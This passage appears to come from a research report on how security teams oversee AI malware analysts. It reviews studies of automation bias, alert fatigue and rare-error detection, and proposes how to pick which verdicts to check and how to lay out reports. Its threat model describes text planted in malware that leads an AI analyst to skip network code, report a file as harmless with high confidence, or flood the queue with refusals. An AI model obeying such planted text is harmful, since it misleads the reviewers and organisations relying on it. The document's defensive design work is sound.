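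More recent work on entirely synthetic X-rays also suggests that a warning helps but leaves many errors. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study of 17 radiologists. Before they knew its purpose, 41% noticed that some images were AI-generated. Once they knew, they distinguished real images from synthetic ones with 75% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The 41% and 75% figures measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the warning helped. RSNA also reports that more experienced radiologists were no more accurate.

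Unlike a corrupted AI report, the altered scans were themselves the evidence, and the radiologists had no untouched copy to consult. *CT-GAN* concludes that the best defence is for the scanner to sign each scan digitally, so that software can detect any later change. This defence relies on provenance, the record of where evidence came from, so the radiologist does not have to spot the change.

### What carries over to security reviewers

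Unlike most of these participants, security reviewers can often run the program, and they know that its author may be trying to deceive them. How much this helps depends on what they test and what they suspect.

Running the program helps most when the AI analyst reports a specific problem. If it reports a buffer overflow, the reviewer can run the program and try to trigger it, though participants in the study by Basque and colleagues could not do this. If the analyst says the program is clean, the reviewer has to work out what malicious behaviour would look like and create the conditions for it. Running the program can miss such behaviour, as it did for the developers with the poisoned assistant, who were free to run their code but did so to confirm that it worked.

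Expecting deception may also help malware analysts less than it seems to. They are suspicious of the file but may scrutinize the AI analyst's report less because it comes from their own side. A reviewer may distrust every string in a program and still accept a summary based on those strings. The radiologists' results suggest that a warning has to make people look in the right place, and that this is hardest when the attacker has hidden something.

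The spyware's clean antivirus record did not fool the experts in the malware classification game run by Aonzo and colleagues. They could see a separate account of what the program had done, whereas the radiologists had only the altered scan and most of the exam participants had only the explanation. This comparison across experiments is loose, but it suggests that access to evidence the attacker has not shaped matters more than general expertise or suspicion. A sandbox record can provide such evidence if the reviewer reads the record itself and not only the AI analyst's account of it.

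No published experiment appears to have given professional security analysts AI reports that an attacker had corrupted. The closest work may be *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), which planted defects in reports from security operations centres to compare methods of evaluating them. Some of these defects kept the conclusion but removed the reasoning that connected it to the evidence, and a report corrupted by an attacker may have no such gaps.

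A direct experiment would give working analysts their usual tools and a mixture of reports on comparable files. Wrong reports would have to be rare, as they are in most real work, with a few containing ordinary errors and a few containing errors caused by planted text. Comparing how often analysts caught each kind would show whether corrupted conclusions are harder to spot. In the experiments on explanations and altered scans, three-quarters of the material that unwarned participants saw was wrong or altered, yet they still did not become wary.

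## Choosing which conclusions to check under a limited workload

Wrong conclusions are rare in most security work, and reviewers receive far more conclusions than they can check. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which security operations centres received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. The teams could not handle 67% of these and reported that 83% were false alarms.

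*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites measurements from one large centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, a team that receives 4,484 alerts a day would see a real attack roughly every other day.

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and judgement caused by a long run of mostly false alarms. According to the same survey of research, tired analysts suppress whole classes of alert, skim the queue by severity, or rely too heavily on the severity score that a tool assigns. These shortcuts are often reasonable, because an analyst may have learned that a certain alert nearly always has an innocent cause, but an attacker can exploit them to avoid detection.

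An AI analyst can read every alert, but the reviewer then has a queue of conclusions instead of alerts. Unless somebody decides which conclusions to check properly, the reviewer will probably take similar shortcuts.

### When AI output grows faster than review

The best measurements of this problem come from software development, where colleagues normally review each proposed code change (a pull request) before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of changes they completed.

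By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by handing review to software.

| Share of code changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

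The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change carefully and have no comments, so the figures don't prove that people stopped checking. But if the extra reviews had been as thorough as the old ones, at least some would probably have produced comments.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is less reassuring about corrupted conclusions, because developers reverse a change when somebody notices a problem, and attackers try to avoid detection. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so its output probably grew more than most companies' would.

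Open-source projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for changes with traceable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", a separate contributor category, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

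Reviewers do not automatically give the riskiest work the most scrutiny. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that most open-source changes written by a person with AI help closed without any explicit review. About two-thirds of these changes came from people who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved these people's work faster and with less scrutiny than core members' work, though a cautious project would presumably do the opposite.

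### Attention over time and competing tasks

A team with too few reviewers could ask them to check more conclusions and spend less time on each. Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, suggests that this makes each check less effective.

In *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016), 24 volunteers played the part of a network defender for 40 minutes. They watched a scrolling list of internet addresses and port numbers and pressed a key whenever a new entry matched one already on the screen. The researchers varied how fast the list moved and how often a match appeared. On average, the volunteers caught about 80% of the matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last.

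| Share of updates containing a match | 8 updates a minute | 16 updates a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% caught | 77% caught |
| 5% | 89% caught | 56% caught |

People missed nearly half of the rare matches at the fast pace, but at the slow pace rare matches were no harder to catch than common ones. Each condition had only six people, and the combined effect of speed and rarity narrowly missed statistical significance. Sawyer and colleagues point out that an attacker could use such weaknesses to "hack the human rather than the machine", for instance by generating harmless activity that speeds up the stream.

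Unlike reading a report, spotting matching numbers is a perceptual task. Hundreds of laboratory studies have found that detection declines over time, but *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* found very little change in a task that depended more on thinking. A reviewer who works through one report in detail may therefore decline less than the volunteers who looked for matching numbers. Approving a hundred one-line verdicts in a row is more like what those volunteers did.

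Other duties also weaken monitoring. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were much worse at catching its failures than those with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable.

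Setting aside time for reviewers to check AI conclusions, so that they aren't doing it between phone calls about a live incident, may not be enough to prevent automation bias. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies and found the bias even in people who had only one task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the machine's answer was hard to verify. Deciding whether a program is malicious is a diagnosis of this kind. The evidence is uneven because few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

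### Checks that take more work

The effect of difficulty is easiest to see in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), an experiment that recorded what people looked up. In it, 120 medical students prescribed drugs for imaginary patients on a simulated computer system. One drug in each scenario was dangerous for that patient. The system's safety alerts were correct in some scenarios, wrong in others and switched off in the rest. The students could check a drug reference at any time.

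In scenarios where students opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it when the alerts were off, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when the alerts were right. They spent 20% of their time on it in the complex scenarios and 34% in the simple ones. The complex scenarios took about twice as long, so by a rough calculation the students read for about a minute in either case. But the complex scenarios had eight drugs to check instead of three, so the students seem to have spent less time checking each drug.

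Less checking was associated with more mistakes, but the students were no more prone to automation bias in the complex scenarios. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier report on the same experiment, found that neither complexity nor interruptions affected these errors. Reviewers are therefore likely to check less of a difficult report, but how much harm this does will depend on the task.

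Many students who opened the reference for the dangerous drug still prescribed it, 46% when the alerts were wrong and 35% when the alerts were off. A security team that tracks only how many reports its reviewers opened would count many failed checks like these as successes.

### Errors that hardly ever appear

Apart from any effect of tiredness, people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the first experiment on it, in which Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of searches and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

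The effect can be much larger for individual kinds of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 types of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, but a reviewer who is good at spotting the usual errors could similarly miss one that an attacker has just invented.

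In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested the effect with cyber attacks. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks succeeded significantly more often at the 1% rate. As automatic defences remove more attacks, the human therefore becomes more likely to miss those that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call a prevalence paradox. Each person at the 1% rate saw only about three attacks, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact size in an office.

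For AI analysts, the paradox means that a better system reduces the danger less than its error rate suggests. If the share of clean verdicts that are wrong falls from 5% to 0.5%, reviewers see a tenth as many errors but will probably catch a smaller fraction of them. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Heudel and colleagues also report that automation bias is especially strong in ambiguous or low-prevalence cases and under time pressure.

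Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Earlier work suggested that people stop searching sooner or become more willing to answer "nothing there". Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people do 1,420 searches each and, after a quarter of the searches, asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the tendency to miss rare targets. If that is right, shorter or more varied sessions would help a reviewer more than a reminder to be thorough, though the study did not test such sessions.

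*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several plausible remedies that failed to remove the effect: forcing a delay before people answer, splitting the display into smaller parts, and showing people which areas they had not yet looked at. Adding a second searcher had mixed results. Inserting extra cases with known answers helped, but mainly with targets that resembled the inserted ones.

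These were mostly visual searches that lasted a few seconds, so the percentages won't apply to reports that take ten minutes to check. The direction of the effect is still a good reason not to ask reviewers to glance at everything. A team will usually do better to check a small number of conclusions properly, choosing ones that are more likely to be wrong.

### What 60 checks can find

How much the choice matters is easy to calculate. Suppose that an AI analyst produces 970 clean verdicts in a day. An attacker has corrupted five of them, and the reviewers have time to check 60. For any group of verdicts,

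*corrupted verdicts reached = corrupted verdicts in the group × share of the group that reviewers check*

If the team chooses its 60 checks at random from all 970, it will reach an average of 0.31 of the five (5 × 60/970). It will reach none of them on about 73% of such days.

Now suppose the team can pick out a high-risk group of 120 files, and that four of the five corrupted verdicts are in it. If the team uses all 60 checks there, it will reach two of the four on average (4 × 60/120). The chance of reaching at least one corrupted verdict rises from 27% to 94%, with no increase in staff time. However, the team will miss the fifth corrupted verdict, which lies outside the group.

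The four-out-of-five figure is invented, and a real team would not know how many of the corrupted verdicts its high-risk group contained. But the group doesn't have to be very good to be worth using, because it beats random choice if it contains more than 0.62 corrupted verdicts on average, the number expected in 120 files picked at random.

A high-risk group is also less useful when it is large. If the team defines "high risk" so loosely that 400 of the 1,000 files qualify, and the same four corrupted verdicts are among them, 60 random checks within that group will reach only 0.6 corrupted verdicts on average.

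### Why low confidence is a poor guide to corruption

A team needs a rule for deciding which files go into the high-risk group. One option is to check the conclusions in which the AI analyst has the least confidence. Many systems can attach a confidence score to a verdict, either by prompting the model to rate its own certainty or by measuring how strongly its output favoured that verdict over the alternatives. This rule takes little effort to apply and makes sense for ordinary errors. If the model is more often wrong about tangled or incomplete code, and its scores reflect this, the verdicts with the lowest scores will include more than their share of mistakes.

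An attacker has good reason to make the AI analyst report high confidence in a wrong conclusion. Someone who tests planted text on a similar model can also ask that model for a confidence score, then keep the version that produces a clean verdict with high confidence. Crawford and McClure's automated search often solved a similar problem, where the obstacle was a filter rather than a confidence threshold.

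If the score rises with the amount of supporting evidence, an attacker who plants false corroboration could raise it without trying to, just as false corroboration got past the check that counted records separately in Santos-Grueiro's test.

In the example, if all five corrupted verdicts have high scores, a team that uses its 60 checks on the lowest scores will reach none of them. Choosing at random would reach 0.31 corrupted verdicts on average, so the rule is then worse than no rule, because it steers reviewers away from the attacker's files. This argument is based on how other attacks work, not on a recorded case of an attacker tuning malware against a confidence score. Still, teams should treat low confidence as at most one of several reasons to check a verdict, and should never exempt a verdict because its confidence is high.

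### Stakes and warning signs

Checking the conclusions with the highest stakes is meant to reduce the expected damage rather than the number of errors. A team may sensibly prefer catching one corrupted verdict about a program headed for the payroll server to catching four about programs on spare laptops.

This rule is also harder to manipulate from inside the file. The team knows from its own records which machine would run the program, what that machine can reach and who uses it, and text planted in the file can't change those facts. The attacker can still choose where to send the file, and might break into an unimportant laptop first to reach the payroll server later, so a team should count what a machine connects to as part of the stakes. The stakes also depend on the action that follows a verdict. A clean verdict that releases a file to every employee deserves more attention than one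 that leaves it in quarantine for another day.

Warning signs are features of the analysis that suggest something went wrong. Earlier sections described several of them:

- The model refused the task or stopped partway.
- A tool crashed, or part of the file did not fit into the model's context window.
- The report makes a claim about code that the AI analyst never retrieved.
- The searches behind the verdict all came back empty.
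- A filter found text in the file that seems to address a language model.

Software can search the activity log for most of these signs, so the reviewers can save their 60 checks for the files it flags. Refusals and aborted analyses need separate treatment because they are not clean verdicts.

Unread code should count as suspicious only when a claim in the report depends on it. An agent may leave much of any large program unread, and if every large program counts as suspicious, the high-risk group will be too big to help reviewers choose what to check.

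The attacker has less control over these signs than over a confidence score, if the surrounding software keeps the log and the model cannot edit it. But the signs will not reveal cases where the analyst retrieved the right function and then relied on a false label in it.

An attacker can also flood the high-risk group with harmless files that each contain text meant to make the model refuse. Adding 480 such files would increase the group from 120 files to 600, so 60 checks would reach, on average, only 0.4 of its four corrupted verdicts instead of two. One defence is to group files that show the same sign for the same reason and check a few from each group. If all 480 files contain the same strange paragraph, they need only one investigation. A sudden rise in refusals is itself worth investigating.

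### Why some checks should stay random

Any fixed rule for choosing which files to check leaves some that nobody will ever check. An attacker who learns the rule, or guesses it from which files get through, can make sure that their own files are among the unchecked ones. If all five corrupted verdicts lie outside the high-risk group, a team that checks only that group will never find any of them.

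Random selection gives every verdict some chance of being checked. The table shows how many of the five corrupted verdicts the team checks on average if it uses some of its 60 checks on files chosen at random from the other 850.

| How the team spends its 60 checks | Four of the five are in the high-risk group | All five are outside it |
|---|---|---|
| All at random from the 970 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| All in the high-risk group | 2.00 | 0 |
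| 50 in the group, 10 from the rest | 1.68 | 0.06 |
| 40 in the group, 20 from the rest | 1.36 | 0.12 |

Ten random checks reduce the team's expected catches by about a third of one on a day when the rule works, and add very little on a day when it fails. They help more over a longer period. If the attacker keeps sending five such files a day, ten random checks a day raise the chance of reaching at least one of them within 12 days from zero to about even.

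The first corrupted verdict found outside the high-risk group also reveals a gap in the team's definition of high risk. The reviewers can look for what the corrupted file has in common with others, recheck similar verdicts from the past weeks, and change the definition. The team learns less from a corrupted verdict inside the high-risk group, since it was already looking there.

Random checks also give a less biased estimate of how often clean verdicts are wrong. A team that checks only suspicious files will overestimate the error rate if it applies the result to all files, and one that checks only low-confidence files may miss all the errors an attacker caused. But if 45 of the 970 verdicts were wrong, 60 random checks would miss all of them about one day in 20. A single day without a catch is therefore weak evidence that the five wrong verdicts in the example don't exist.

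Software should make the random choice, because a person who picks "at random" may drift towards files that look quick to check, and an attacker could learn to make a file look tedious. Until the verdict takes effect, the attacker should also have no way to find out which files the team selected. The team has to judge how many checks to set aside for random selection. A small share may be enough if it faces mostly copied, carelessly made malware, but it should set aside more if it expects a patient opponent to study its procedures.

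### When the reviewer misses what is there

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer who checks a corrupted verdict always recognises it. The results from the medical students make that look very optimistic. The number of errors that the team catches depends on one more factor:

*corrupted verdicts caught = corrupted verdicts reached × chance that a check exposes the corruption*

If reviewers recognise only half of the corrupted verdicts they check, random selection catches on average 0.15 of the five instead of 0.31, and using all 60 checks on the high-risk group catches one instead of two. The chance that the targeted checks catch at least one falls from 94% to about 69%.

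Reviewers' chance of recognising an error may depend on how the files are selected. Corrupted verdicts make up about 0.5% of all 970 files but 3.3% of the high-risk group. If the low-prevalence effect applies here, reviewers will be more alert when checking the high-risk group, because errors are less rare there. Suppose they recognise 60% of the corrupted verdicts in that group but only 30% in a random selection. Targeted checks would then catch 1.2 corrupted verdicts and random checks about 0.09. Targeting would catch about 13 times as many, compared with about six and a half times as many if recognition rates were equal. The 60% and 30% are invented, but research on rare targets gives some reason to expect a difference in that direction. It also implies that reviewers will perform worst on the random checks. Mixing the random files, unlabelled, into the same queue as the high-risk files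 may help reviewers stay attentive.

The same formula shows when faster checks would catch more corrupted verdicts. Halving the time per check would let the team cover all 120 high-risk files and reach all four corrupted verdicts there instead of two. The team would catch more only if reviewers remained more than half as likely as before to recognise each one. If recognition fell from 50% to 30%, they would catch an average of 1.2 instead of one. If it fell to 20%, they would catch 0.8.

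Reviewers' ability to recognize errors could fall that far for clean verdicts. To find what the AI analyst left out, a reviewer has to open the program or a sandbox record, which takes time however quickly they read the report. A shorter check can only confirm that the report is consistent with itself, and a corrupted report may well be. A team can't tell from the number of completed checks whether its reviewers are spending enough time to find omissions, just as the number of approvals at the software company did not show how carefully anyone had read the code. To find out, the team has to measure how often its reviewers catch known errors at each speed, for instance with planted test cases.

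## Presenting AI findings so that reviewers can catch errors

How likely a reviewer is to catch a corrupted verdict also depends on what the reviewer sees on the screen. The screen's designer chooses whether the verdict or the evidence comes first, whether reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and what appears beside the verdict, such as an explanation, a confidence figure, a list of limitations or links to the code. Researchers have tested most of these choices against ordinary errors, usually with members of the public. They have not tested them against an attacker, so what follows about attacks is mostly inference.

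### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Public bodies that use automated assessments usually show officials the machine's answer first. One example in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) is RisCanvi, which estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see its assessment and then confirm or change it. They reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend.

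Agudo and colleagues tested whether the timing of AI advice matters. In the first of two experiments, 150 people read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. After reading the statements, they received wrong advice from a supposed AI, either before or after giving their own judgement. Across both experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when it came before the judgement. Showing reviewers the evidence before the AI's conclusion may therefore not be enough to protect them if they have not yet committed to an answer.

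Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that interrupt people when they would quickly accept advice. One made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only if they clicked a button. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

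| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut reliance on wrong advice by a quarter without lowering overall accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

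Participants rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they found the task no more difficult. They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Across the whole experiment, people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A security team that lets its reviewers vote on a screen may therefore choose one that leaves them more likely to miss the AI's errors.

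Later results are mixed, and adding a reflective question to a review form has not been proven to help reviewers catch errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, while others had to say what would happen if one of its steps changed. The first group accepted fewer flawed drafts than the second, but neither differed significantly from people who had no extra task. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, suggested that looking for assumptions made people's feedback less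 accurate.

Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong, but adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time if it was right.

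That stubbornness helps when a reviewer suspects a file that the AI analyst has wrongly cleared, but it is dangerous when the reviewer has quickly judged a file harmless and the AI analyst has correctly found malware. Letting reviewers record "not sure", along with what would settle the question, might reduce this danger, although none of these experiments tested it.

To save time, a team might show reviewers the AI's answer only when it conflicts with their own. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with 86 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Overall accuracy was about the same as when the advice appeared immediately. But in about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, the person had already made the same mistake, so nothing prompted them to reconsider.

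An attacker could make such shared mistakes more common. If the reviewer starts with the held attachment's strings, the note about the harmless parser may mislead both the reviewer and the AI analyst, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The first judgement is safer when based on records the attacker did not write, such as a sandbox's list of connections. The screen should show the evidence even when the reviewer and the AI analyst agree.

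### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation can make an answer more convincing without making errors easier to find. *Who Does What?* cites evidence that explanations lead people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers are. In an experiment reported in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had one piece of information about each case that they knew the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's reasoning made them trust the AI more and use that information less. A reviewer who knows that a supplier never sends programs by email might similarly give that fact too little weight after reading a fluent report.

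Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. On this view, an explanation helps only if it makes checking much easier. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also highlighted its route, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

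The highlighted route had no clear effect in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve unaided, it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. Giving the same route as a list of directions worked no better than giving no explanation. The most effective version turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

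Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each maze they got right also led them to accept fewer wrong suggestions, although the bonus in the emissions experiment had made little difference.

Most explanations in security reports are written descriptions, so a reviewer who reads a paragraph about a function still has to find the code and compare the two. A screen that opens the function at the relevant line makes this check easier. Complete explanations also help. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 474 people in total, on finding shortest paths and correcting text. According to its abstract, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full ones reduced it more.

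In the maze studies, every wrong answer came with a route that visibly broke the rules. A corrupted report may lack that safeguard. A corrupted AI analyst can accurately explain a harmless function and leave out the malicious one, or it may write a false explanation that is as persuasive as a true one. The blue route suggests a more dependable approach, which is to have ordinary software mark any claim that fails a mechanical test, such as a quotation that does not appear in the file.

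### Explanation styles tested with security analysts

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining AI recommendations about security alerts. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a background in IT security each sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false alarms. They saw four alerts with each type of explanation.

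One style showed a confidence bar, and another gave two or three sentences of reasoning. A third gave a counterfactual, which stated what would have changed the recommendation, such as the alert's source not being on a list of known threats. The last, a hybrid, showed a confidence bar and let participants open the reasoning.

| | Confidence bar | Written reasoning | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
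| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Self-reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

People made significantly more correct decisions with the counterfactual and hybrid styles than with either of the other two. The difference between the counterfactual and the hybrid could be due to chance, and the counterfactual was more tiring. Participants read the written reasoning quickly, and some novices accepted it uncritically.

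This is useful early evidence because half of the participants were working analysts, but it doesn't show which style best exposes errors. Rajhans gives no separate results for right and wrong recommendations, so higher accuracy may mean that participants accepted more good advice, not that they rejected more bad advice. The trust score, which Rajhans calls "trust calibration", measures only self-reported trust. The study also didn't test a screen without explanations. Each person saw only four alerts in each style, so the gap between the best and worst styles is less than one alert per person.

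Under attack, a counterfactual has the same weakness as any other explanation the model writes. If planted text caused a clean verdict, the useful counterfactual would be that the AI analyst would have checked the network code if the text had not been there. The model may not report this, or may give a different reason that sounds plausible. Where a filter has found suspicious text, software could remove it from a copy of the material, rerun the analysis and show both verdicts. A changed verdict would be a strong warning. The filter may have missed other planted text, so an unchanged verdict would prove little.

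### Confidence figures and stated limitations

Confidence figures did poorly in these experiments. Buçinca and colleagues tested one of their ordinary designs by displaying the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low, and people did no better with it than with the explanation alone. Kokje and colleagues added a score for how similar the two faces were, and a comparison across their experiments suggested that people did better without it. In Rajhans's experiment, people were least accurate with the confidence bar alone, and 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details.

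An attacker who can raise the AI analyst's confidence in a wrong verdict also controls the confidence figure the reviewer sees. A warning that appears only when confidence is low could be especially misleading, because its absence would reassure the reviewer about a corrupted verdict. A team that wants to keep the figure could show it only after the reviewer has recorded a judgement, when it is less likely to discourage checking.

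Stating a system's limitations may not make people more careful. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues showed 418 members of the UK public 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. One group had learned beforehand that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. On a 100-point scale, this group trusted individual predictions about six points more than a group that had seen no examples of the system's output beforehand.

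The warning may not have caused this difference. The group that received it had also seen examples of a confident and an unconfident prediction, and this group did not differ significantly from one that had seen such examples without the warning. Ventura and colleagues found that disclosure had some effect on how well trust matched the system's performance, but the effect depended on the measure. The particular predictions people saw mattered more than the introduction they received. Participants rated their trust but never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the experiment is weak evidence of what reviewers would do.

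A general disclaimer such as "this system can make mistakes" gives a reviewer nothing to check. It is more useful to tell the reviewer about specific limitations of the analysis, for example that the last third of the file did not fit into the context window. The surrounding software should compile the list of limitations from its own log, because a corrupted AI analyst can leave out the one that matters.

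### Links to the exact code or log entry

No published experiment appears to have tested whether links to raw evidence help security reviewers catch errors. The nearest evidence comes from the maze studies, where a highlighted route helped when it made a difficult answer easy to check. A link can do the same if it opens at the relevant lines. Even experts avoid reading long stretches of code line by line, so reviewers probably won't make much use of a link to the top of a very long function.

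In a safe design, the AI analyst links a claim to its evidence by supplying only an identifier, such as the address of a function or the number of a log entry. The software then fetches the original content and displays it beside the claim, so the reviewer can see whether the AI analyst invented the function or misquoted the log. If the AI analyst supplies the quotation itself, the screen may look identical, but the reviewer is only checking the claim against more of the AI's output.

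A working link shows that the evidence exists, but the evidence may not support the claim. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians often thought that a source supported a wrong answer. The attacker may also have written the linked content, so the screen should show where it came from. The screen should also group links that lead to the same original text, so that one planted sentence doesn't look like several findings.

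Links help reviewers least with omissions, because the AI analyst chooses what to link. It can attach genuine links to ten harmless functions and none to the malicious one. If the AI analyst claims that a program contacts no server, the software could list every function that appears able to open a connection and mark those the AI analyst retrieved. Malware may hide the system functions it uses, so this list can also be incomplete, but the AI analyst doesn't decide what goes on it.

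### One report in two layouts

Suppose that the held attachment contains a function that downloads text from the web address and runs it as a command. The AI analyst followed the planted note, skipped the network checks and concluded that the program was harmless. A report that puts the verdict first might look like this:

- **Verdict:** Harmless (96% confidence).
- **Explanation:** The program reads settings files. Its strings, its decompiled code and a tool's summary all identify it as a configuration parser. It contacts no server.
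- **Limitations:** The analysis did not include running the program.

A screen that puts the evidence first could use the same analysis but withhold the verdict until the reviewer has recorded a judgement:

| Claim | What the software found |
|---|---|
| The program reads settings files | Function 12, opened at the line that reads the file |
| The program is a configuration parser | One sentence from the file, repeated in three tool outputs |
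| The program contacts no server | No supporting evidence. Functions 31 and 47 can open connections, and the AI analyst retrieved neither |

The layouts make different errors visible:

| Error | Verdict first | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| The AI analyst never read the network code | Hidden by the statement that the program contacts no server | Visible |
| One planted sentence counts as three findings | Looks like strong support | Visible |
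| The AI analyst cites a function that does not exist | Hidden | Visible, because the link fails |
| The AI analyst draws a wrong conclusion from correct evidence | Visible if the explanation includes the faulty step | Hidden until the reasoning appears |
| The AI analyst reads the right function but believes a false label in it | Hidden | Visible only if the reviewer reads the code |
| The program downloads its malicious part after it starts | Hidden | Hidden, unless the evidence includes a run in which this happened |

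The evidence-first screen suits this attack better, but it can make it harder for reviewers to see how separate facts fit together. A function that reads saved passwords and another that uploads a file may each look ordinary in its own row. The AI analyst's reasoning is therefore still worth showing after the reviewer has recorded a judgement, because it may connect facts the reviewer considered separately.

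## Checking a single conclusion step by step

An evidence-first screen can show a reviewer that nothing supports a claim, but someone still has to find out whether the claim is true. In the case of the held attachment, the AI analyst has reported a harmless configuration parser with no network activity. A reviewer could check that conclusion in nine steps:

1. Write down rival explanations for the file before reading the verdict.
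2. List the claims on which the verdict depends.
3. State what evidence each claim needs.
4. Read the raw code or log entries behind those claims.
5. Design a test that would come out differently if a claim were false.
6. Run the file in isolation if the result could change the decision.
7. Look for anything the AI analyst skipped, cut short or refused.
8. Record each claim as validated, hypothesis or insufficient.
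9. Accept the verdict, reject it or escalate the case.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on security reviewers. Some steps come from the habits of expert reverse engineers, and researchers have tested others separately, mostly in software or in other professions. The order is flexible. A reviewer could start by looking for skipped work, for instance, since that takes little time and may show which code to read first.

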